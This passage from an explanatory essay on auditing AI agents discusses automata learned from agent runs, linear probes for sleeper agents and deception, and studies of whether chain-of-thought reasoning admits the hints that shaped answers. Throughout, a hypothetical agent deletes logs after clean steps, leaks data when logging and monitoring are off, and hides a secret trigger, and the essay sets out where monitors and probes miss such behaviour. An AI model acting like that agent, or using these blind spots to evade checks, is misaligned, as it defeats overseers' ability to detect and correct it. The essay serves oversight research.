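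The final step removes transitions but never states, so "delete_logs" stays in the automaton with no arrow leading to it. This state is a good clue for an auditor who notices it, but she won't reach it if she only follows arrows from the start.

Merging fewer states would preserve more of the history but make the automaton larger. An older algorithm, k-Tails, keeps two states apart if their next k symbols can differ. For the comparison to reach the deletion and separate the first clean step from the second, k would have to be about 100. Even with k = 2, Cho and colleagues got 1,544 states on a dataset of desktop tasks, compared with 25 for their own method. RPNI, which merges very little when it has no examples of forbidden behaviour, produced 62,495.

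### How many runs it takes

Cho and colleagues also calculate how many runs their method needs. Suppose runs are independent and each transition appears in a run with probability at least p. The chance that a particular transition is missing from all N runs is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−Np). With r transitions, the chance that at least one is missing is at most r times as large. To keep this below δ, they need

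N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

Their automaton for one set of coding tasks has 51 transitions. With δ at 5 per cent, the formula gives 693 runs if every transition appears in at least 1 per cent of runs. If the rarest appears in one run in a million, it gives about 6.9 million. Their largest dataset has 8,337 runs, so it has a less than 1 per cent chance of containing a given one-in-a-million transition.

The formula ensures that every transition appears at least once, but the method drops transitions that appear only once. If a rare transition never occurs twice in the same run, the same reasoning requires about 920 runs instead of 693, or 9.3 million instead of 6.9 million. Even then, the method is guaranteed only to find the merged automaton, so no number of runs would recover the count of 50.

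### What near-perfect replay shows

Cho and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets of agents that write code, browse the web, operate computers and serve customers. The automata had between 7 and 43 states. On new runs, they could follow an average of at least 99.7 per cent of each run's symbols, a measure called replay fitness. On the datasets with labelled outcomes from real agents, the automata also rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 per cent of real runs whose symbols had been shuffled.

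If the automaton left out the log deletion, this score would barely change. The invented run has 102 symbols if it ends with the result of the deletion, and the automaton can follow at least the first 100. Averaging that run's score with those of 999 runs that replay perfectly gives a fitness above 99.99 per cent.

High fitness also doesn't show that the symbols are detailed enough. On the coding tasks, fitness was still perfect when the only two symbols recorded who had sent each message. Another algorithm, EDSM, also scored 100 per cent after merging everything into a single state that accepts any sequence. The tests with random and shuffled sequences matter for this reason, but most of those sequences are nothing like real runs, and a safety auditor is more interested in small deviations. When the researchers deleted one symbol from runs of a telecoms support agent, the automaton still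 accepted 39 per cent of the altered runs, so an agent that skipped an identity check might pass.

The automaton accepts such runs because replay checks only whether each symbol may follow the one before it. At most steps, the previous symbol is the information that matters. For the coding agent, knowing it reduces the average uncertainty about the next symbol from 2.16 bits to 1.06, and also knowing the one before that reduces it only to 0.80. But a defection that depends on the last 50 steps barely changes this average.

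The automata were more useful for predicting which runs would fail. The predictions reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the telecoms tasks and 0.89 on a benchmark of safe and unsafe runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Replay fitness alone scored about 0.5. The predictive power came from how unlikely each transition was and from statistics about each state, such as the number of visits, error rate and message length.

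A simpler alarm, meant to stop coding runs early, scored slightly lower than flagging every run would have. It caught 95.5 per cent of failures, and 85.9 per cent of its alarms were correct, but 84.3 per cent of all runs failed. Its F1 score, which combines the first two figures, was 0.904, compared with 0.914 for flagging every run.

### One automaton for four language models

Cho and colleagues built one automaton for each of three sets of customer-service tasks, using runs from four language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) that had all done the same tasks. Each automaton replayed every model's runs on its set with a fitness of 100 per cent. The researchers conclude that the structure of the behaviour depends more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the model.

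The perfect score is weak evidence for the researchers' reading. Merging preserves every transition in the runs used to build the automaton, so one built from four models' runs will almost inevitably replay all four. A better test is to build the automaton from one model's runs and replay another's. In that test, fitness was 96.2 per cent on airline tasks, 97.2 per cent on retail and 99.0 per cent on telecoms. These figures support that reading, at least for tasks with a fixed set of tools and a strict order of turns.

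They also mean that an auditor can't use this automaton to tell the four models apart. If one waited for 50 clean steps before deleting logs and another deleted old logs at any time as routine maintenance, both could produce the same states and arrows. Successful and failed runs gave identical structures on the customer-service tasks. On the coding tasks, successful runs used only 9 of the 25 states, while failed runs used all of them.

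Statistics for each state recover some of the difference between models. A failure predictor trained on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.877 on new runs by the same model and 0.786 on runs by the others. For the worst pair it was 0.54, barely better than guessing. The models therefore fail in partly different ways, and the differences show up in how often they visit a state and what happens there. For the two agents that delete logs, an auditor could record the earliest step at which each one deletes. One agent never deletes before its fifty-first step, and the other sometimes does. The auditor would have to think of recording this but wouldn't need to know the number 50 in advance.

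### Letting a language model choose the symbols

Cho and colleagues wrote their mapping from messages to symbols by hand for each dataset. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do the mapping. They studied a penetration-testing agent, which looks for weaknesses in a computer by trying to break into it, and recorded 20 runs on each of 12 practice machines. The language model proposes categories for the actions and results in these runs, merges categories with similar meanings, and labels every step using the final list. The Alergia algorithm then turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability on each transition.

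The main gain is that symbols can reflect what a message means. A result's category covers how useful it was and what it was about, so an error and an important discovery get different symbols. The hand-written mapping might label both "tool:text". In the invented run, a language model could label results as "clean" or "warning", which would preserve part of the condition for the deletion. Alergia can also preserve more history than merging by the last symbol, because it keeps two states with the same symbol apart if different symbols tend to follow them in the data.

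In one of the resulting chains, the agent used the decisive weakness immediately after finding it in only 30 per cent of cases and otherwise went on exploring. The researchers also used the chains to guide smaller models one step at a time. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 23 of 60 runs with this help and in 1 of 60 without it, so the chains contain information about how the agent succeeds. The experiment didn't test whether they also record rare or unwanted behaviour. Twenty runs are few for that purpose, since something the agent does in one run in ten has a 12 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them.

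The drawback is that a language model's labels now determine which differences between actions are preserved. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues deliberately omit low-level detail to bring out recurring patterns. If the labelling model put "delete the logs" and "delete temporary files" into one category called "clean up", no later step could separate them. In this study, DeepSeek V4 Flash both drove the agent and labelled its runs. Nothing suggests that its labels were misleading, but an auditor who suspects a model of hiding something should not rely on that model to label its own actions.

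The researchers then simplify the chains for human readers, which can remove more information. One method keeps only the paths that lead to success and reduced a chain from 57 states to 7. It would delete any misbehaviour off those paths. An auditor could apply the same method to paths that lead to a forbidden action, if that action has its own label. Another method keeps the most probable transitions from each state and merges states that form loops. It reduced a chain from 41 states to 7, but it also put a step that mattered for success inside a merged block of 11 states, a risk the researchers warn about.

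An auditor can partly check the labels, because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues store a list of the commands behind each action category. She could look up "clean up" and see which commands the agent ran. But the list contains only frequent commands, so it might omit a single deletion of the logs, and she would have to check the original runs to find it.

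## What do linear probes leave out?

Decision trees, Horn rules and automata all relate a model's inputs to its behaviour. A linear probe uses the numbers the model computes in between, so it can sometimes detect a behaviour before the model acts. But it can do this only for an input the model is processing, so it can warn about that input but doesn't describe the policy.

### How to train a probe

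A language model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, usually thousands of numbers. A researcher who wants a probe for harmful requests takes three steps:

1. She collects harmful and harmless requests and labels them 1 and 0.
2. She runs each request through the model and records the activations z at one layer, often at the last token. The model itself doesn't change.
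3. She fits one weight for each activation, and a constant b, so that requests labelled 1 get high scores and the others get low scores.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give the score for the most common version, a logistic probe:

P(label is 1) = σ(w·z + b)

Here w·z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts w·z + b into a score between 0 and 1. The score is above 0.5 exactly when w·z + b is above zero. A simpler method sets w to the average activations of the texts labelled 1 minus the average activations of the others, which leaves only a threshold to choose.

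Probes began with image networks. As *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts, Alain and Bengio showed in 2016 that linear classifiers could pick out features such as cats and dogs more easily the deeper the layer. Researchers keep probes simple because a very flexible classifier might compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations. Lee and Kondor (2026) warn in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that its success could then reflect the classifier's own power rather than anything the model represents.

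### A reading covers one input

Suppose an auditor has a probe that perfectly detects when the example agent drops its rules. If a request contains the right code, the probe's score is close to 1. But she can't work out the code from the probe's weights, because they apply to activations, not to bits of the request. To learn which inputs raise the score, she has to try them, as she would with membership queries.

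A sample of 10,000 random requests would almost certainly not include the code, so the probe would detect nothing, just as it would for an agent with no trigger. However accurate the probe is, finding nothing on ordinary data therefore doesn't rule out a rare trigger. An exact tree would show her the trigger's conditions even if no request had ever met them.

The probe does have one advantage over the tree. She doesn't need a feature for the code, or even to suspect that a code exists. If somebody sends the code, the alarm goes off for that request, and she can read it to see what was unusual.

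An analyst can train linear probes only for states she has labelled examples of. Each probe also reduces thousands of activations to one weighted sum. Lee and Kondor use the term "probe-invisible subspace" for all the directions in which activations can change without affecting any probe in a set. One set they moved between models had 11 probes, so it could respond to at most 11 independent directions out of thousands.

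The agent refuses harmful requests unless the user is authorised, but a probe for harmful requests gives a high score in both cases. The score shows that the agent has recognised the harm. An auditor who takes it to mean that the agent will refuse is wrong whenever the user is authorised. To predict refusals, she would need a probe for refusal itself, or a second probe for authorisation and a reason to combine the two.

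### What a weighted sum can express

Let l′ be 1 when logging is off and m′ be 1 when monitoring is off. The agent leaks when both are off, which is the same as

l′ + m′ − 1.5 > 0

A condition of this form is linearly separable, meaning that one weighted sum and one threshold sort every case correctly. The exception is also separable, since the agent refuses when h − a − 0.5 > 0. So is the trigger, because a weighted sum can count the bits that match the code k, with the threshold set at 19.5. If the activations contain these features in a readable form, a linear probe can express all three behaviours. However, the training data would have to include the code for the probe to learn the right weights for it.

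Exclusive-or is different. Suppose the agent leaks when exactly one of logging and monitoring is off, and write f(l′, m′) = w₁l′ + w₂m′ + b. Whatever the weights are,

f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) = f(0, 0) + f(1, 1)

because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. A correct rule would need both terms on the left to be above zero and neither term on the right to be, which is impossible. The best a linear rule can do is to get three of the four cases right. For example, "at least one is off" is wrong only when both are off. With more bits the best rule gets worse, and for whether an odd number of 20 bits are ones, it is right on about 59 per cent of inputs.

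This limit disappears if the network has computed the combination. A single artificial neuron can calculate an activation x that is 1 when both switches are off and 0 otherwise. Then l′ + m′ − 2x − 0.5 is positive when exactly one switch is off and negative otherwise. So whether a linear probe can express an exclusive-or depends on the model as well as the probe.

### Whether models compute such combinations

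*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the strong claim that networks represent all their features as directions in activation space from the weak claim that they represent some features this way. The strong claim has clear counterexamples, such as language models representing the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim has good support, but according to the survey, evidence that a network represents one feature as a direction isn't evidence that it represents another that way. For example, finding a good linear probe for harmful requests is no reason to expect one for "exactly one safeguard is off".

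Lee and Kondor tested exclusive-or by placing two values at random in a 64-dimensional space and having probes predict whether the values were equal. A linear probe was right 50.1 per cent of the time, while a quadratic probe, which can also multiply activations together, was always right. This confirms the algebra, but no model had processed the values, so nothing could have computed their combination before the probe was applied.

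In a safety example, they also tried to detect replies that mismatch the request, either by complying with a harmful one or by refusing a harmless one. A mismatch is the exclusive-or of risk and refusal. A linear rule reached an AUROC of 0.906 and a quadratic rule reached 0.976, where guessing scores 0.5. Both rules received only a risk score and a refusal score. The gap therefore shows that those two scores are not enough for a linear rule, but the model might still have computed the mismatch elsewhere in its activations.

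The grammar tests have a similar limit. Linear rules scored between 0.73 and 0.76 at detecting whether a subject and a verb agree in number, and the best quadratic rules scored between 0.90 and 0.96. But each pair combined a subject from one sentence with a verb from another, so the model never processed the two words together.

There is also evidence that models compute many exclusive-ors, including some with no obvious use. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks (2024) that directions for them are common in models. This helps an auditor who wants to detect an exclusive-or, but it can mislead one who is probing for something else. Suppose she trains a probe for "logging is off" in a laboratory where monitoring is always on. "Logging is off" and "exactly one safeguard is off" are then true of the same examples, so she can't tell which one the probe has learned. When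 monitoring is off too, which is when the original agent leaks, the first is true and the second is false.

In practice, probes often still work after changes like this, and *Compressed Computation* offers an explanation from a toy network. A linear probe could read both the plain feature and the exclusive-or from that network, but its largest weight was 4 for the plain feature and about 13 for the exclusive-or. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it favours the plain feature. This makes the mistake less likely, but only training data with both settings of the monitoring switch would remove the ambiguity.

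### Where probes have worked

The best-known success of linear probes is a 2024 experiment by Anthropic on "sleeper agents", which are test models with a planted behaviour. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. The researchers wanted a probe, built without knowledge of the trigger or the bad code, that could detect when a model was about to misbehave.

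The researchers used two training texts. Each contained a question to the model about whether it was a helpful AI, with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no", at the last token and in a middle layer, and used the difference as the probe's weight vector w. They then scored new prompts before the model had written anything, and the AUROC was 99.3 per cent.

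Several checks make a fluke unlikely. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training, and it worked on other sleeper agents with different base models, triggers and harmful behaviours. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were generally much worse. But probes built from questions unrelated to defection also did well if one answer was obviously false, with an AUROC of up to 98.7 per cent, so the original probe may have responded to something broader than an intention to do harm.

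The researchers then found that, in the model's middle layers, the year strongly separated the activations for coding questions but hardly affected those for other questions. The model was therefore representing something close to "the year is 2024 and this is a coding question", which is when it defects. This combines two conditions, like the example agent's "both off", and here the network had computed the combination in a form that a linear probe could read.

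The researchers could include the trigger in the test prompts because they had planted it themselves. They acknowledge that an auditor of a real model wouldn't have such examples. The auditor could still have built the same probe from the same two texts, but if all her test prompts had given the year as 2023, the probe would have flagged nothing.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) studied deception without a planted trigger in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes where the model deceived spontaneously, for example about insider trading. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 for these probes on a 70-billion-parameter model. This is stronger evidence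 for auditors than the sleeper-agent results, because the deception in the tests differed from that in the training data.

Some probes even work on models they weren't trained on. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe built on one family of models also worked on two others, and a probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with a perfect score. The models were small, though, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they lied only when told to. When Lee and Kondor moved probes from a Qwen model to a Mistral model, the results varied by topic. The AUROC fell only from 0.975 to 0.972 for sentiment, but from 0.974 to 0.669 for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules).

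### One true alarm in 10,000

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare enough. Let d be the share of real cases that a probe detects, f the share of harmless cases on which it gives a false alarm, and p the probability of the behaviour. Then

share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

If a behaviour occurs once in a million requests, a service that handles 100 million requests a day will see it about 100 times a day. A probe with 99 per cent detection and a 1 per cent false alarm rate would catch 99 of these and also give about a million false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 10,000 would be real. In a laboratory test where half the prompts contain the trigger, 99 per cent of the same probe's alarms would be real.

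The probe is still useful because it reduces the number of requests to check by a factor of about 100. A slower, more expensive check could then examine the requests it flags. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about one in 100 of the remaining alarms would be real. A second probe on the same activations would probably share many of the first probe's mistakes, so the improvement could be much smaller.

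Alternatively, an auditor can raise the threshold. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in a million. By the 3/n rule, she would need about three million harmless requests without a single alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low.

AUROC doesn't show whether such a threshold exists. Suppose 0.7 per cent of harmless prompts score higher than every prompt with the trigger, and the other harmless prompts all score lower. The AUROC is 99.3 per cent, the same as Anthropic's, but any threshold that keeps false alarms below 0.7 per cent misses every trigger. Anthropic's scores separated the groups much more cleanly than this, but the AUROC alone doesn't show that. Moustafa and colleagues accept that real lie detectors need strict limits on false alarms, and leave the question to future work.

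The calculation also depends on who sends the requests. A probe that detects the code 99 per cent of the time would flag nearly every request from an account that always sends it, but an average of one request in 100 from an ordinary account. Counting flags by account would therefore expose repeated use quickly, though not a single use.

### When the kind of lie changes

Probes often do badly when the test lies differ from the training lies. Using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four other kinds. The table shows the AUROC of a logistic probe at an early layer (a fifth of the way through the model) and a later one (two-thirds). The last column is for probes trained on the same kind of lie as the test.

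| What the model lies about | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

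The last column shows that a linear probe could usually read the information from the activations. The probes in the other columns had learned the wrong direction. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the probes in the last column read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive. But the follow-up question alone doesn't explain their success. A follow-up probe trained on the original collection of lies averaged 0.41 here, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported nearly perfect results with such a question.

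The AUROC of 0.13 in the bottom row is worse than guessing. It means that the probe scores a random honest answer as more deceptive than a random lie 87 per cent of the time. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to simple fabrications. Alternatively, the probe may respond to tone, since the lie in this test is a cautious denial and the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge. Reversing the probe would give a good detector, but an auditor would need labelled examples of this kind of lie to know to reverse it.

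In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated why deception probes do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. They used some of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.706 and 0.874 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, respectively.

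They then reduced the role-play activations to their 100 main directions of variation and searched for a subset that would transfer. With 8 to 15 of these directions, a probe trained only on role-play almost matched the probes trained on the test data. A full probe seems to fail because it also gives weight to directions that reflect the role-play setting. But the search used labelled examples from each test to choose the directions, and an auditor wouldn't have labelled examples of a kind of deception she had never seen.

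As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each direction and judge whether it was likely to generalise. The 19 directions it rated highest raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, a useful gain for deception that resembles the training data. On sandbagging, which resembles that data less, the AUROC rose only slightly, to 0.662.

Different kinds of deception seem to have something in common. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for 16 kinds. For half of these kinds, the probe trained for that kind was not among the three best at detecting it, and many probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery. A general signal of deceptive intent would explain this, although most of the results come from one model with 9 billion parameters.

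A linear probe meant to detect whether a statement is true can instead track the answer the model is about to give. This happened in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, where Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether statements were true, and varied the instructions. Llama 3.1 got 97 per cent of simple affirmative statements right under neutral instructions and 10 per cent under instructions to deceive, but linear probes predicted the model's answer well in both conditions.

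When a model is honest and well informed, "this statement is true" and "the model will answer 'true'" agree on nearly every example. A probe trained on honest answers could therefore be detecting either one. The difference appears only when the model lies, because only a probe for truth would then contradict the answer and expose the lie.

### Planted triggers may be unusually easy to detect

A common objection to the sleeper-agent result, which Anthropic's researchers also raise, is that planting the behaviour may have created the signal that the probe detects. Training taught the models to switch between two modes in response to one simple cue, which might well produce one large, clear difference in the activations. Anthropic's figures suggest that the difference was very large. In some layers it was the main source of variation in the activations for coding questions, and the best of 1,000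 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3 per cent.

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, goes further and argues that deception which develops naturally would produce patterns too complex for linear probes. He found that the paths activations take through two small models differ between kinds of response, but he did not run any probes on them, so his claim that probes would fail is a prediction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes detected deception that nobody had planted, which counts against the strongest version of that claim. But a model that lies when a scenario tempts it to is different from one that has learned, without anyone intending it, to defect when it is unobserved. Nobody yet knows how easily a linear probe could detect the second kind.

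### Can cryptography guarantee that a probe will fail?

Haralambiev reports that probes for deceptive intent detected a model that represented its hostile behaviour as harmful, and largely missed one that behaved almost identically but represented its behaviour as justified. He also offers a proof that, for some triggers, no efficient probe can do better than guessing.

The proof uses a pseudorandom function F, which takes a secret key and an input and returns a string of bits. Nobody without the key can efficiently tell its outputs from random ones. Suppose a model misbehaves on input x whenever the first bit of F(x) is 1. The argument then has three steps:

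1. An observer without the key can watch the model on as many inputs as time allows, but can't predict its behaviour on a new input better than by tossing a coin. If she could, she would have a way to distinguish F from a random function.
2. The model computes its activations efficiently, and a probe is a quick calculation on the activations. Together they form an efficient method of prediction.
3. By the first step, this method can't beat a coin toss either.

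The first step is correct under the usual assumptions of cryptography, but it doesn't apply to the probe, because the observer in that step doesn't have the key and the model does. The model has to compute the first bit of F(x) to act on it. If it stores that bit in a single activation, a probe with a weight of 1 on that activation and a threshold of 0.5 is always right. This model meets every condition that Haralambiev sets for the probe to fail, so his conclusion doesn't follow.

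Haralambiev partly concedes this in a note, where he writes that the proof treats the model as a black box and assumes that its weights hide how it computes the trigger. He calls the extension to an observer who can see inside the model a conjecture. Someone might be able to obfuscate a network's circuits so that its intermediate activations reveal nothing useful, but unpredictability from outside doesn't show that an ordinary network's activations are this uninformative. Even in an obfuscated network, the final layer computes a score for each possible next token as a weighted sum of activations, so a linear probe there can always identify which of two tokens has the higher score, though by then the auditor could just read the output.

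The proof also concerns triggers that cover half of all inputs. An auditor would see the misbehaviour they cause within a few random tests, even if she couldn't predict when it would happen next. For a trigger as rare as the agent's code, accuracy is the wrong measure, because a probe that never raises an alarm is almost perfectly accurate.

A decision tree, a set of Horn rules or an automaton predicts behaviour from the input alone. If a trigger depends on a pseudorandom function with a secret key, no efficient method that only queries the model can extract one that predicts the trigger. A linear probe might still detect the trigger, because it reads activations that the model has computed with the key.

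Haralambiev's experimental result doesn't depend on the proof and may have a simpler explanation. He built his probes from examples of a model admitting to danger or dishonesty, and a model can do harm without being in either state. If this explains the result, the problem is the choice of labels, and the auditor could try training a probe on harmful acts that a model treats as justified, provided she can find enough examples.

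## What do a model's stated reasons for one decision leave out?

A linear probe can detect only the states for which somebody has labelled examples. Ordinary language doesn't have this limit, because a model can itself write a sentence that states the example agent's exception, its trigger or its defection. So if a model's explanation omits one of these behaviours, the explanation either covers too little or is false, rather than being limited by what language can express.

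*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes natural language explanations, which are free-text reasons for an answer, from chain-of-thought reasoning, which a model writes step by step before it answers. Both are rationales because they concern a single decision. The model takes this reasoning as input when it produces the answer, so the reasoning can affect the decision, but a reason written after the answer cannot have affected it.

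Sun also separates three qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, and useful if it helps somebody with a task. Suppose the lender's model refuses everyone over 90, but gives low savings as the reason for refusing a 92-year-old. That explanation is plausible, because a human loan officer might have written the same, but the model would refuse her again even if she doubled her savings.

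### A true reason leaves the policy open

Suppose the example agent refuses a harmful request from an unauthorised user and writes, "I refused because the request was harmful." The explanation is true, since the agent would have complied with a harmless request. But an agent that refuses every harmful request, whoever sends it, could truthfully write the same sentence, so an auditor can't tell from it which agent she has.

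A request can be harmful or harmless, and its sender authorised or unauthorised, so there are four combinations and 16 possible policies of complying or refusing. The agent's refusal of a harmful request from an unauthorised user rules out eight of them. If its rationale means that it would have complied had this user's request been harmless, that rules out four more. The remaining four policies differ only in how they treat authorised users. An auditor who instead reads the rationale as a general rule that the agent refuses harmful requests infers a false policy, even though the stated reason is true.

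Nothing in an ordinary request prompts the agent to mention its trigger. A full account of why it followed its rules would include the fact that the code was wrong, but that is true of every code except one out of 1,048,576. People also leave out conditions that are nearly always present, such as the oxygen in the room when they explain that a dropped cigarette caused a house fire.

When logging is on, the defecting agent doesn't leak the data because somebody could catch it, and writing this would expose the defection. If the agent writes "the data is private" instead, its stated reason is false, not just incomplete.

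To describe the policy, a rationale would also have to say what would have changed the decision. After a refusal, an auditor could ask for the smallest change that would have led the agent to comply. "A harmless request" and "an authorised user" are both truthful answers, and the second reveals the exception. She could then ask what would have changed the decision for the same request from the same user. If the trigger overrides the agent's other rules, a truthful answer would list the bits of the code to change, and changing them would give her k, which is as much as she would learn from an equivalence query.

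Language models are bad at saying what change to an input would have altered their decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports a trade-off between validity (the proposed change alters the decision) and minimality (the change is no larger than necessary). By default, models propose changes that are valid but far from minimal. For the agent, such a change might be a harmless request from a different user with a different code, from which the auditor would learn almost nothing. The models did not try to predict their own answer to the altered input, and prompting them to do so made no significant difference. An auditor can check each proposed change by running the model once, but this won't reveal conditions the model never proposes.

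### How often models mention a hint that changed their answer

A model's stated reason is usually hard to prove false because nobody knows the real one. Researchers get around this by adding a known influence to the prompt. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes early work by Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. These features systematically shifted models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them.

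Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, also often leave out what influenced their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two of them by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an auditor shouldn't assume that longer reasoning is more complete. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

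Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the case as influenced and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 7,161 of 10,276 influenced cases, or 69.7 per cent. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had little to do with their size.

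These figures depend heavily on the judge. Young's main judge was a single language model, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it. An alternative method accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
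| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata includes this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion, probably because models usually mention it but often write as if they had reached the answer independently. An auditor who searches for the word "professor" would find it but could still misidentify the reason for the model's answer.

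Young measured a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model all contributed. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

People who see only the final answer see the hint acknowledged much less often. By a keyword count, models acknowledged it in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. Some of the gap may just be due to brevity, since a short answer to an exam question leaves out most of the reasoning.

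### When the condition arrives through a tool

In these tests, the hint comes with the question. An agent might instead find the decisive fact in a file. For instance, the example agent could learn from a settings file that monitoring is off. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models in a similar situation. In one question, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model could find out whether the user was liberal or conservative. This cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails or browsing history.

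The researchers counted only answers that took a stance where the same model had not committed itself without the cue. They then calculated how often a model followed the preference without recording the decision to do so:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 40 per cent of those, then 30 per cent of all answers follow the preference with no record of the decision.

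Across the models, between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the preference, depending on how the cue arrived. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than from a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. They followed the preference without recording it 3 to 21 points more often when the cue came from a tool result. The 11 models that took a separate reading test each identified the preference more than 80 per cent of the time, so the models had not simply failed to understand the cues.

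Instructions did not reliably help. When the researchers told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer, the gap in unrecorded adoption narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models got worse at recording cues from the user. Telling models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

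Adapting an answer to someone's politics is very different from leaking data, and a model may treat it as ordinary courtesy that needs no comment. But an agent would probably also receive a fact such as "monitoring is off" through a tool and in raw form, and in this study written reasoning recorded the least under those conditions.

### False reasons without a planted hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that models gave false reasons when answering ordinary questions. The researchers asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. Either argument could pass inspection alone, and the fault shows only when someone compares the two. Preliminary evidence suggests that the real cause was a bias toward answering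 yes or toward answering no. The rate of these contradictions was as high as 13 per cent for one production model, but only 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it omits a hint. For example, a hint favouring answer B may lead the model to look for arguments for B, find a convincing one and answer B because of it. Researchers can test whether the reasoning produced the answer by altering the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did when they cut it short or inserted mistakes. According to Young, they found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

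This is a fair defence of the reasoning, but it doesn't help an auditor much. She wants to know that a hint favouring C would have led the model to C, and she can't learn that from a sound argument for B.

### The positive case

Hint tests work only on models that follow hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models stop following hints as they improve, and that the tests don't measure what an explanation gets right. They therefore measured whether explanations help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

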